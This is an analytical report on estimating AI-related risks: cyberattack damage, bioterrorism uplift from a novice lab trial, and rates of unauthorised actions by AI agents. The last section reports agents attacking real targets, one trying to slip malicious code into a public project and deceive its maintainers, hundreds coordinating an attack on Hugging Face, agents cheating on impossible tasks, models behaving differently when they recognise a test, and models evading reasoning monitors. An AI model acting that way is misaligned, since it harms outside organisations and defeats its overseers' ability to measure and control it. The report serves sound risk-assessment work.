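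Defences have also changed since 2017, and Halstead and Righetti say that their worst case may not apply today. About 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could have infected if they lacked the latest updates. Attackers would now probably have to combine three or four exploits to get the control that one gave them then. The highest price one broker offers for an exploit has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, which suggests that elite exploits are harder to find, though it may also mean that they are worth more because more of the economy depends on software. On the other hand, Halstead and Righetti counted about five elite exploits that attackers used for the first time in 2025, compared with about one a year from 2020 to 2024. They used an AI model for the count, and nobody outside has checked it. Planners have no measured ratio for scaling the $100 billion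 up or down, so the range should be wider.

AI also helps defenders, and this is the hardest change to allow for. It can find flaws for software companies to fix before anyone exploits them. Halstead and Righetti leave this out of their formula, so their cost increase of $1 billion to $10 billion applies only if defenders gain nothing from AI. In the simplified calculation, defenders would have to stop 28% of all attacks to cancel the smaller increase, and 71% to cancel the larger one. Halstead and Righetti think the balance between attackers and defenders is uncertain and will probably shift over time.

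Respondents also considered two policies, giving trusted defenders the models four months before everyone else and keeping the models closed with added safeguards. The median expert and superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with an unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough.

Later data may not settle these disputes. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates and arrives at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An increase of $10 billion is 2% of the central estimate, far too little to detect in such data. People would notice a worm that caused $10 billion of damage, but a planner could wait many years for one and would learn little from each year without one.

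### The forecasts and Claude Mythos

The median expert forecast that AI would meet the condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At the time of the survey, the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits, and Mythos was far better at writing exploits.

Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative, meaning that the dates are too late, so they are not cautious estimates for planning defences. When they wrote, they did not think that AI had met the condition, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would meet it. They have not studied Mythos's exploits in depth.

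A planner should therefore drop the dates but can keep the damage estimates. These estimates describe how much the risk would rise if AI had this ability, so the ability's early arrival does not make them wrong. They will become outdated more slowly, as defences and attackers change. The UK AI Security Institute's trend for hacking tasks, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, is a better basis for the timing than a survey from before Mythos.

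### Benchmark scores as attack parameters

The research group SaferAI uses a different method, with more parameters and more ordinary attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has the form

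annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers first estimate every parameter for attackers who use little or no AI. These baseline estimates draw on past incidents, case studies and security firms' data, and an expert reviews each model. To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers multiply the success rates of its steps. If an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 60% and 40%, it succeeds 12% of the time.

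They then estimate uplift from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five for each parameter. For each task, they ask experts what the parameter would be if attackers had an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. Suppose the experts put a step's success rate at 45% for a model that can solve tasks that take the fastest human team up to 10 minutes, and at 60% for one that can solve tasks that take up to 2 hours. A model that can solve tasks of up to 65 minutes is halfway between them, so the planner would use 52.5%.

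The experts give ranges and revise them after a discussion. A simulation then draws from all the ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

Several small increases can multiply into a large one in such a model. If AI raises the number of attackers by 25%, the number of attempts per attacker by 50%, the success rate by 75% and the damage per success by 25%, total damage is about four times as high. A worm model that includes only the number of people who can develop an exploit would miss most of that increase.

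In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time already raised the estimated damage. All four parameters contributed, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. But the numbers are experimental, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact values for decisions. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, the researchers simulated experts with language models, and one human checked the results for implausible values. The simulated estimates were close to the human ones for probabilities, but often much lower for quantities such as the number of attackers.

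The human experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a serious weakness for forecasting because the hardest tasks correspond to models that planners have not seen yet. Once a model can solve every task, the mapping provides no further guidance.

#### The planted estimates

Murray and colleagues tested whether their review process catches mistakes. They took 12 baseline probabilities for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, replaced three of them and the reasons for them with false ones, and gave all 12 to one cybersecurity expert. They warned him that some values might be false but didn't tell him which.

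| Step | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the attacker's code | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

He objected to all three false estimates in the right direction, and the researchers conclude that the process works, at least for cyberattacks. If he had picked three of the 12 estimates at random, his chance of finding these three would have been 1 in 220. But Murray and colleagues publish only his comments on the false estimates. If he also called several of the real ones a little high, the result is much less impressive. The test also had only one reviewer, and he knew to expect false values, which made it easier than normal work, where reviewers get no warning.

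Even a perfect score would show only that the reviewer and the researchers hold similar beliefs. The researchers had marked their evidence for each of the three original estimates as weak, so both could be wrong. The researchers recognise this problem and want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, so that the results can disprove the predictions.

#### Are the parameters independent?

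Touzet and colleagues, from the same group, had criticised earlier attempts to quantify AI risk for treating connected parameters as independent. The nine models are open to the same objection. Murray and colleagues reply that they estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and estimate all uplift for a given level of AI ability. Multiplying the probabilities is then correct even if the steps depend on each other. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from one expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about several parameters, the run combines those pessimistic estimates.

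That answers the objection for the steps of an attack, but not for the rest of the model. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers to keep the computation manageable, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose 100 attempts with a 10% success rate and 300 attempts with a 30% success rate are equally likely. The average number of successes is (10 + 90) / 2 = 50, but multiplying the average success rate of 20% by the average of 200 attempts gives only 40.

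The researchers also mention that one problem could distort every parameter at once. If the tests fail to bring out what an AI model can do, the model will seem weaker than it is at every step of every attack, and all nine damage estimates will be too low.

Very large attacks need to be modelled separately, because the experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average attack and do not cover the spread between ordinary attacks and extreme ones. Murray and colleagues recommend this separation, and Halstead and Righetti model extreme losses from worms this way. For common attacks, SaferAI's approach has the advantage that planners can check it against new incidents. One of the models predicts that criminal groups will each carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that include a threat to publish stolen data when AI can reliably solve all the tasks in BountyBench, one of the model's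 two benchmarks. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. If AI reaches that level and the number of attacks per group hardly changes, a planner who has borrowed the predicted increase should reduce it.

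## Historical rates and laboratory trials in estimates of AI-assisted bioterrorism

Estimates of the damage from computer worms can start from WannaCry and NotPetya, but no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) therefore breaks such an attack into parts for which some data exist, and estimates how AI would change each part. Righetti also co-wrote the worm report and is a senior author of a laboratory trial that tested one of the parts.

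### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti considers only lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model is

expected deaths per year = people with the means × share who can do the laboratory work × share who get past the practical obstacles × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic.

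He estimates the first four separately for three groups. The table shows his central values, with an arrow where he expects very capable AI to change a value. The last column is the product of the others.

| Group | People | Can do the laboratory work | Get past the obstacles | Would try, per million per year | Chance of an attack per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.6% → 1.2% |
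| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.16% → 3.4% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.05% → 1.0% |

(Righetti's tables label the fourth column as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his text treats the numbers as success rates.)

The three groups' combined chance of an attack is 0.8% per year without AI and 5.7% with it. Righetti estimates, based largely on private conversations with experts, that a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. In his simulations, the risks are 0.15% and 1.05%. On the scale that British officials use for malicious acts, the likelihood score would rise from 2 to 3.

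The share who would try comes closest to being a historical rate. Righetti looked for science graduates who had pursued a biological weapon and might have chosen one that spreads from person to person if they had been able to. He counts about two cases in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million per year. Two cases are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.036. Public records probably miss some plots, so he also looked at other rare violence. Attempts to assassinate US presidents, for example, occurred at a rate of about 0.08 per million Americans per year. He estimates 0.03 for graduates, which is between the two rates.

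For trained biologists he uses a rate ten times as high, partly because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. The suspect in the American anthrax letters of 2001 was an anthrax researcher. The tenfold rate is a judgement, and it strongly affects the estimate because biologists account for about three quarters of the risk without AI. If they were only as willing as other graduates, that annual risk would be 0.05% instead of 0.16%.

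### The ten-point condition

The values with AI apply if a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points, and if expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. GovAI summarises the result on its website as a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. In the full report, those percentages are the median answers of 11 reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft, so their broad agreement with him is weak confirmation. Some of their ranges did not overlap.

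Only about a third of the increase in Righetti's own estimate comes from the ten-point rise in the graduates' laboratory success rate. If AI raised that rate from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, the annual risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from his assumptions that such a model would also double the success rate of trained biologists, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make non-biologists twice as willing to try because the work had become easier. Even a trial that measured the ten-point rise perfectly would not test those assumptions.

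Increasing both ability and willingness could matter more than increasing either alone. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the graduates' success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### Two million deaths per epidemic

If 0.5 percentage points of extra risk cause 10,000 extra deaths a year, the average epidemic must kill two million people (10,000 / 0.005). Righetti bases that severity on natural pandemics, much as British officials based theirs on influenza. It could not have come from past attacks, since by one count he cites, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019.

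His estimate ranges from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, with an average of about 2.5 million. Most of the sources he compares imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million, but those averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. An appendix to the same report gives 300,000 deaths for the average epidemic. At that severity, the extra 0.5 percentage points would mean 1,500 deaths a year instead of 10,000.

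Natural pandemics may also be the wrong source. An attacker would intend harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely, but might have to settle for whichever pathogen is easiest to make. Righetti mentions both effects but adjusts for neither.

Righetti's own estimates of 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it are medians of his simulations, not expected values (averages). The averages are far higher because a few simulated outcomes are much worse than the rest. If the results are roughly lognormal, his 90% ranges imply averages of about 8,000 and 58,000. A planner who weighs the cost of safeguards against the deaths they might prevent should use the averages, even though they depend heavily on the least certain part of the distribution.

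### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can at least test the ten-point condition. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They had safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

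Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

By Newcombe's method, the interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, so a 10-point gain is just outside it. Righetti's condition also concerns a harder task, done from start to finish, while Hong and colleagues simplified parts of the work and supplied the materials. The models of mid-2025 probably did not meet the condition, but it allows three months, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. More time might have turned some of that progress into completed tasks.

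The trial had only nine successes in total, so it cannot rule out a large relative effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). Their direct estimate for the whole core sequence, from the same model, is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), lower than the 2.9 a planner would get by cubing the single-task estimate.

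Using even the higher ratio has little effect on Righetti's result. If AI made science graduates 1.42 times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else, the annual risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. At 2.62 times, it would be 0.21%.

A planner who relied on written tests would have expected a much larger effect from AI. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). Such tests, which OpenAI also used for gpt-oss, leave out hands-on laboratory work, where a mistake can waste a week.

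### Newer models and more capable people

The trial's result applies to the models of mid-2025, and how long it stays useful depends on why the novices failed. Better models could change the result a lot if the earlier models gave bad advice, but may not change it much if the novices lacked tacit skill, which people acquire only through practice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit skill was not the only obstacle. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that, in one of the harder tasks, people with AI requested materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often than people without it. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

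Better AI advice should help, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models that measures how much. People may also fail to use a model's full capabilities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a virology troubleshooting test, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

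The result is even harder to apply to trained people. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. AI might therefore help a biologist more than a beginner, and in Righetti's model a small number of biologists have a large effect on the estimated risk. If AI doubled their success in the laboratory and left everyone else unchanged, the annual risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%. That increase is more than twice the one produced by applying the upper end of the trial's range to science graduates.

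Determined attackers would also work longer than the trial's participants. The trial's 39 four-hour sessions add up to 156 hours, about a month of full-time work. In a survey that Righetti uses, the median respondent thought a science graduate's chance of success would rise from 0.8% after three months to 7% after twelve. Few attackers would persist that long, but by his calculation those who did would account for 63% of the successes, and a short trial provides little evidence about them. His model also leaves out larger groups and states, so he regards its estimate as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

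Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It is a reasonable central estimate for novices using 2025 models, but it should not be used as an upper bound for anyone else.

### What forecasters expected, and how they revised

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median predictions with the outcome:

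| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the novices most. But their two medians imply that AI would make success 1.33 times as likely, almost exactly the later pooled estimate for the core sequence, while those of the whole sample imply 2.25 times. The virologists seem to have been wrong mainly about how hard the tasks are for beginners. (The groups were small, so this may be chance.)

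Several surveys have also asked about the risk of an actual epidemic. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. All the values below are annual risks, and all except Righetti's own are medians across respondents:

| Source | Event | Baseline | With more capable AI | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
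| Righetti | Lone attack, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% | Ten more points of success in the laboratory, and help with planning |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | The same |
| Experts in Williams and colleagues | Any human cause, 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | Several abilities, including matching top virologists on a troubleshooting test |
| Parry and colleagues | Any human cause, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | A new trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without |

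Forecasts that depend on a written test are only as good as the test's ability to predict results in the laboratory, and the trial cast doubt on that ability. Respondents in Parry and colleagues' survey lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned that models with strong test scores had not helped novices complete the core tasks. A planner who applied the third row mechanically might instead already move most of the way from 0.3% to 1.5%, because recent models have apparently matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test.

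In the last row, a gain of 20 points raises the risk by 0.4 percentage points, close to the 0.5 that Righetti's reviewers expected from a 10-point gain on a harder task. This only about doubles the risk, a much smaller proportional increase than in Righetti's estimate, because the baseline includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which novices with AI would hardly affect.

The respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, the middle half gave baselines from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Respondents agreed more closely after seeing the trial and each other's answers, but part of that agreement may be misplaced. When asked what share of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, the middle half gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of five successes falls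 in that range, and chance alone would often produce three or eight.

The median forecast for 2030 was 11%. If the internet group stayed near 7%, AI would still add only about four percentage points. But the same forecasters had overestimated the AI group's 2025 result by a factor of five, and they may now be underestimating AI as a result.

### Tacit skill or the worst case

Those who think the risk is low argue that much laboratory work is hard to learn from written instructions. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist quoted in Hindustan Times, stresses that good instructions alone do not produce a virus. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that those who do seldom have the expertise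 and resources.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest form of misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial gives them some support. The researchers had expected cell culture, a core task, to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But 55% of the internet group, which had no AI, and 69% of the AI group managed it without a teacher. The low success rate on the whole sequence came from the other two tasks, and the models' mistakes contributed to the difficulty in at least one of them.

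The case for assuming the worst rests on timing as well as the size of the possible harm. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already available. A company that waits for such a trial before adding safeguards will always rely on evidence about older models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in early 2026 that if an easy way to kill millions became widely available, somebody would eventually use it.

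That is a good argument for safeguards on a new model, because a company can relax them later if a trial finds little effect, but a poor one for setting a public health budget, because money spent on an assumed worst case can't go to natural pandemics. For a budget, the planner needs a central estimate with a wide range. Measures that work against every kind of attacker are easier to justify, because the case for them does not depend on the disputed numbers. In Righetti's model, halving the share of attackers who get past the practical obstacles would halve the risk, with or without AI. The new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which Homeland Security Newswire lists among the news of November 2026, are meant to strengthen those obstacles.

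Assuming the worst "until tests say otherwise" also requires tests large enough to justify dropping that assumption. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) say that tacit knowledge and uncertain biological data make it hard to set credible baselines for measuring uplift. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 370 people for a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, and about 1,150 for a rise to 10%. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to pay for such a trial. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and part of its job is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

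## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in tests and in real use

Righetti's estimate covers deliberate attacks by people. An AI agent can also cause harm that nobody intended, by doing something its user never permitted. For example, the insurance office might let its agent read claims and propose payments, and the agent might find a way to change customers' records as well. To decide how closely to supervise the agent, the office needs to know how often agents act outside their permissions, but Britain's risk register gives no figure for this.

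The rate also needs a unit, usually the run (one agent's attempt at one task), but runs differ in length. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking an unauthorised action in each hour, regardless of what it did before, the chance that it takes at least one is 1% in a one-hour task and 21% in a 24-hour task. A per-run rate from short tests is therefore too low for an agent that works for days.

Before 2026, almost all rates of unauthorised actions by AI agents came from simulated tests. In a simulation, researchers set the permissions, record everything the agent does and know how many runs they made. In real use, permissions are often vague, and a company that catches its agent exceeding them has little reason to publish the case along with a count of the runs that went well.

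### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally produced a rate of unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the live internet. AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It let the agents use the real internet to download tools, but meant them to attack only the simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

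Ten in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method. The average hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

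(The institute attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and 2 to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The split of the runs follows from that.)

The institute would have expected about 26 such runs instead of 10 if it had used only Mythos 5, and 3 or 4 if it had used only GPT-5.6 Sol. An office that plans to use one model should start from that model's row, even though the interval there is much wider.

All these intervals are probably too narrow, because Wilson's method treats the runs as independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one connected line of activity. If the 122 runs carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate widens to about 3–21%.

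The rate also depends on what the planner counts. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that no agent escaped the institute's sandboxes, the sealed environments that separate a test from other systems. The escape rate is therefore 0 in 122, with an upper bound of about 2.4%.

#### Why 8.2% is not a rate for ordinary use

The institute had enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour in the released models. The tasks were hacking challenges chosen for their difficulty. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that such models needed this instruction.

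All of this probably raised the rate, but a planner can't scale it down without knowing by how much. The rate would have been 4.1% if filters had stopped five of the ten runs, and 0.8% if they had stopped nine. Measuring the difference would require running the same tasks with the filters on. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### Two simulations, opposite rankings

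In September the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with the filters off but this time entirely in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also says Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

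OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own simulation, which used tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol.

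| Simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's rate divided by Sol's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The institute's hacking tests | 6.3% | 29.2% | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's coding tasks | 0.13% | 0.06% | 0.47 |

(The second row assumes that Sol did the same number of tasks and that each flag belongs to a different one.)

Using the wrong rate for Astra would make the plan's estimate wrong by a factor of more than 450. A large gap is expected, because ordinary coding work gives an agent far fewer occasions to attack anyone. The reversed ranking is a bigger problem for planners, because it means that the ratio between the models doesn't carry over either. If an office has measured a rate of 0.1% for Sol and wants to predict Astra's, the institute's ratio gives 0.46% and OpenAI's gives 0.047%, about a tenfold difference.

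OpenAI's tasks are the better match for an office that does routine work, but they are still a simulation designed by the developer. Socket points out that the results do not establish that Astra will stay within its permissions everywhere. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords, so the overall count would mislead an office whose main worry is stolen passwords.

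### Hundreds of agents at once

A rate per run also doesn't show whether agents influence each other. The clearest evidence that they do comes from an incident at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In July 2026 OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, with filters turned off. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They reached private records and repositories before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

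If 1,200 agents each had an independent 8.2% chance of acting this way, about 98 would do so, and the number would nearly always fall between 80 and 117. This comparison is only illustrative, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, their tasks differed from those in the institute's tests, and many ran for several days.

The timing is much stronger evidence than the total that the agents did not act independently. Participation among the agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent found a way in and others heard about it. Independent agents would not have changed their behaviour at the same time. The total of 700 doesn't by itself rule out independence, because 1,200 independent agents, each with a 58% chance of taking part, would also produce a total of about 700.

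The 1,200 are also a selected group. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in all, the 700 were 2.3% of them, while a rate of 8.2% would have meant about 2,460. If the planner counts every agent that used the forbidden message board, the rate is 4%. A planner could therefore get a rate of 58%, 4% or 2.3% from the same incident, depending on which agents and actions they count.

#### What a small correlation does

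Dependence leaves the average number of overstepping agents unchanged but makes the number much less predictable. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents, n the number of agents and p the rate, then

variance of the number = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For 1,200 agents at 8.2%, the average is 98 in every row of this table:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | Independent agents that would tell the planner as much |
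| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 104 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents is far too small to notice by comparing them in pairs, but it more than triples the standard deviation. Correlation also weakens the evidence from a large test. With a correlation of 0.1, a clean result from 1,200 agents provides about as much evidence as one from 10 independent agents.

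Agents' failures can be correlated even when the agents don't exchange messages, because they often run the same model and the same faulty task can push many of them in the same direction. In OpenAI's benchmark, 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, by its makers' estimate. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. The institute's faulty prompts had a similar effect, although some of its agents overstepped even with correct instructions.

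Impossible tasks occur in real work too, and a planner can at least adjust for how common they are. Suppose agents take unauthorised actions on 20% of impossible tasks and 0.1% of the others. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, the overall rate is 0.35 × 20% + 0.65 × 0.1%, or about 7.1%. If only 2% are impossible, it is about 0.5%. An office could measure its own share of impossible tasks within a week or two, but it would still have to take the two rates from other sources.

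### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when it takes its surroundings for a test. If s is the share of runs in which it does, then

test rate = s × (rate when it assumes a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it assumes real use).

Tests can understate or overstate how often an agent oversteps in real use, where it assumes that its actions are real. Suppose an agent recognises the test in 80% of runs and always behaves well in those, but oversteps in 10% of the rest. The test rate is then 2%, while the rate in real use is 10%. Now suppose the agent treats a test as a game in which nobody can get hurt, and oversteps in 10% of the runs it recognises as tests but only 0.1% of the others. The test rate is then about 8%, which is 80 times the rate in real use.

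Both patterns are plausible for current models. OpenAI lists test recognition among the limitations of its results for Astra, so those results may look too good. The second pattern may apply to four incidents at Anthropic, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. In these tests, Anthropic's model Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

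The institute's runs could fit either pattern. The institute says, in a passage of its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The Hugging Face case is a little clearer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined anyway. A misunderstanding about what they were allowed to do is therefore not a good explanation.

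A planner could estimate s by reading that reasoning and sorting the runs by whether the model seemed to recognise the test. The resulting rates would be better than nothing, but not reliable enough for a bounding value, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly when researchers instructed them to.

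### A 1% bound and 30,000 agents

Test settings may provoke behaviour that ordinary use would not, but ordinary use involves far more runs. If a tester completes 300 independent runs without an unauthorised action, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. If a company then starts 30,000 agents, a rate of 1% would mean that 300 of them take an unauthorised action.

Much lower rates can also cause trouble at that scale:

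| True rate | Expected number among 30,000 agents | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 26% |

For a 95% chance that none of the 30,000 agents oversteps, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 585,000. Showing that would take about 1.75 million test runs without an overstep, which no outside tester is likely to pay for. These figures apply only if the agents overstep independently of one another. If they all act together, like taxis that all stop in a power cut, a 1% rate means a 1 in 100 chance that all 30,000 overstep.

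For decisions about access, the office can avoid estimating the rate by assuming that the agent will try everything it can reach, which is a bounding value of 100%. This is practical if the agent needs only to read claims and propose payments, because the office can withhold all other access. It is much less practical for work that requires open internet access or the power to change other systems, so the planner still needs a rate for that work.

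The institute now recommends something similar for tests, with limits on what a capable model can reach even if it tries to go beyond its task. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and in effect carried that parameter over to newer ones. It admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

### Counting the runs without incident

The institute published its findings on 4 August 2026. A second outside tester disclosed further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

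Unlike simulations, these disclosures can show that agents will act against real organisations without anyone asking them to, and how people noticed. The institute's security team found the July activity through general monitoring, three days after it began. The disclosures also give a first, weak indication of the damage. None of the institute's ten runs caused harm, but even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a chance of harm of up to 26% per run.

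To calculate a rate, the planner also needs to know how many runs had no incident, which disclosures seldom include. Four incidents in 10,000 comparable runs would be a rate of 1 in 2,500, while four in 10 million would be 1 in 2.5 million. The number of unnoticed incidents is also missing.

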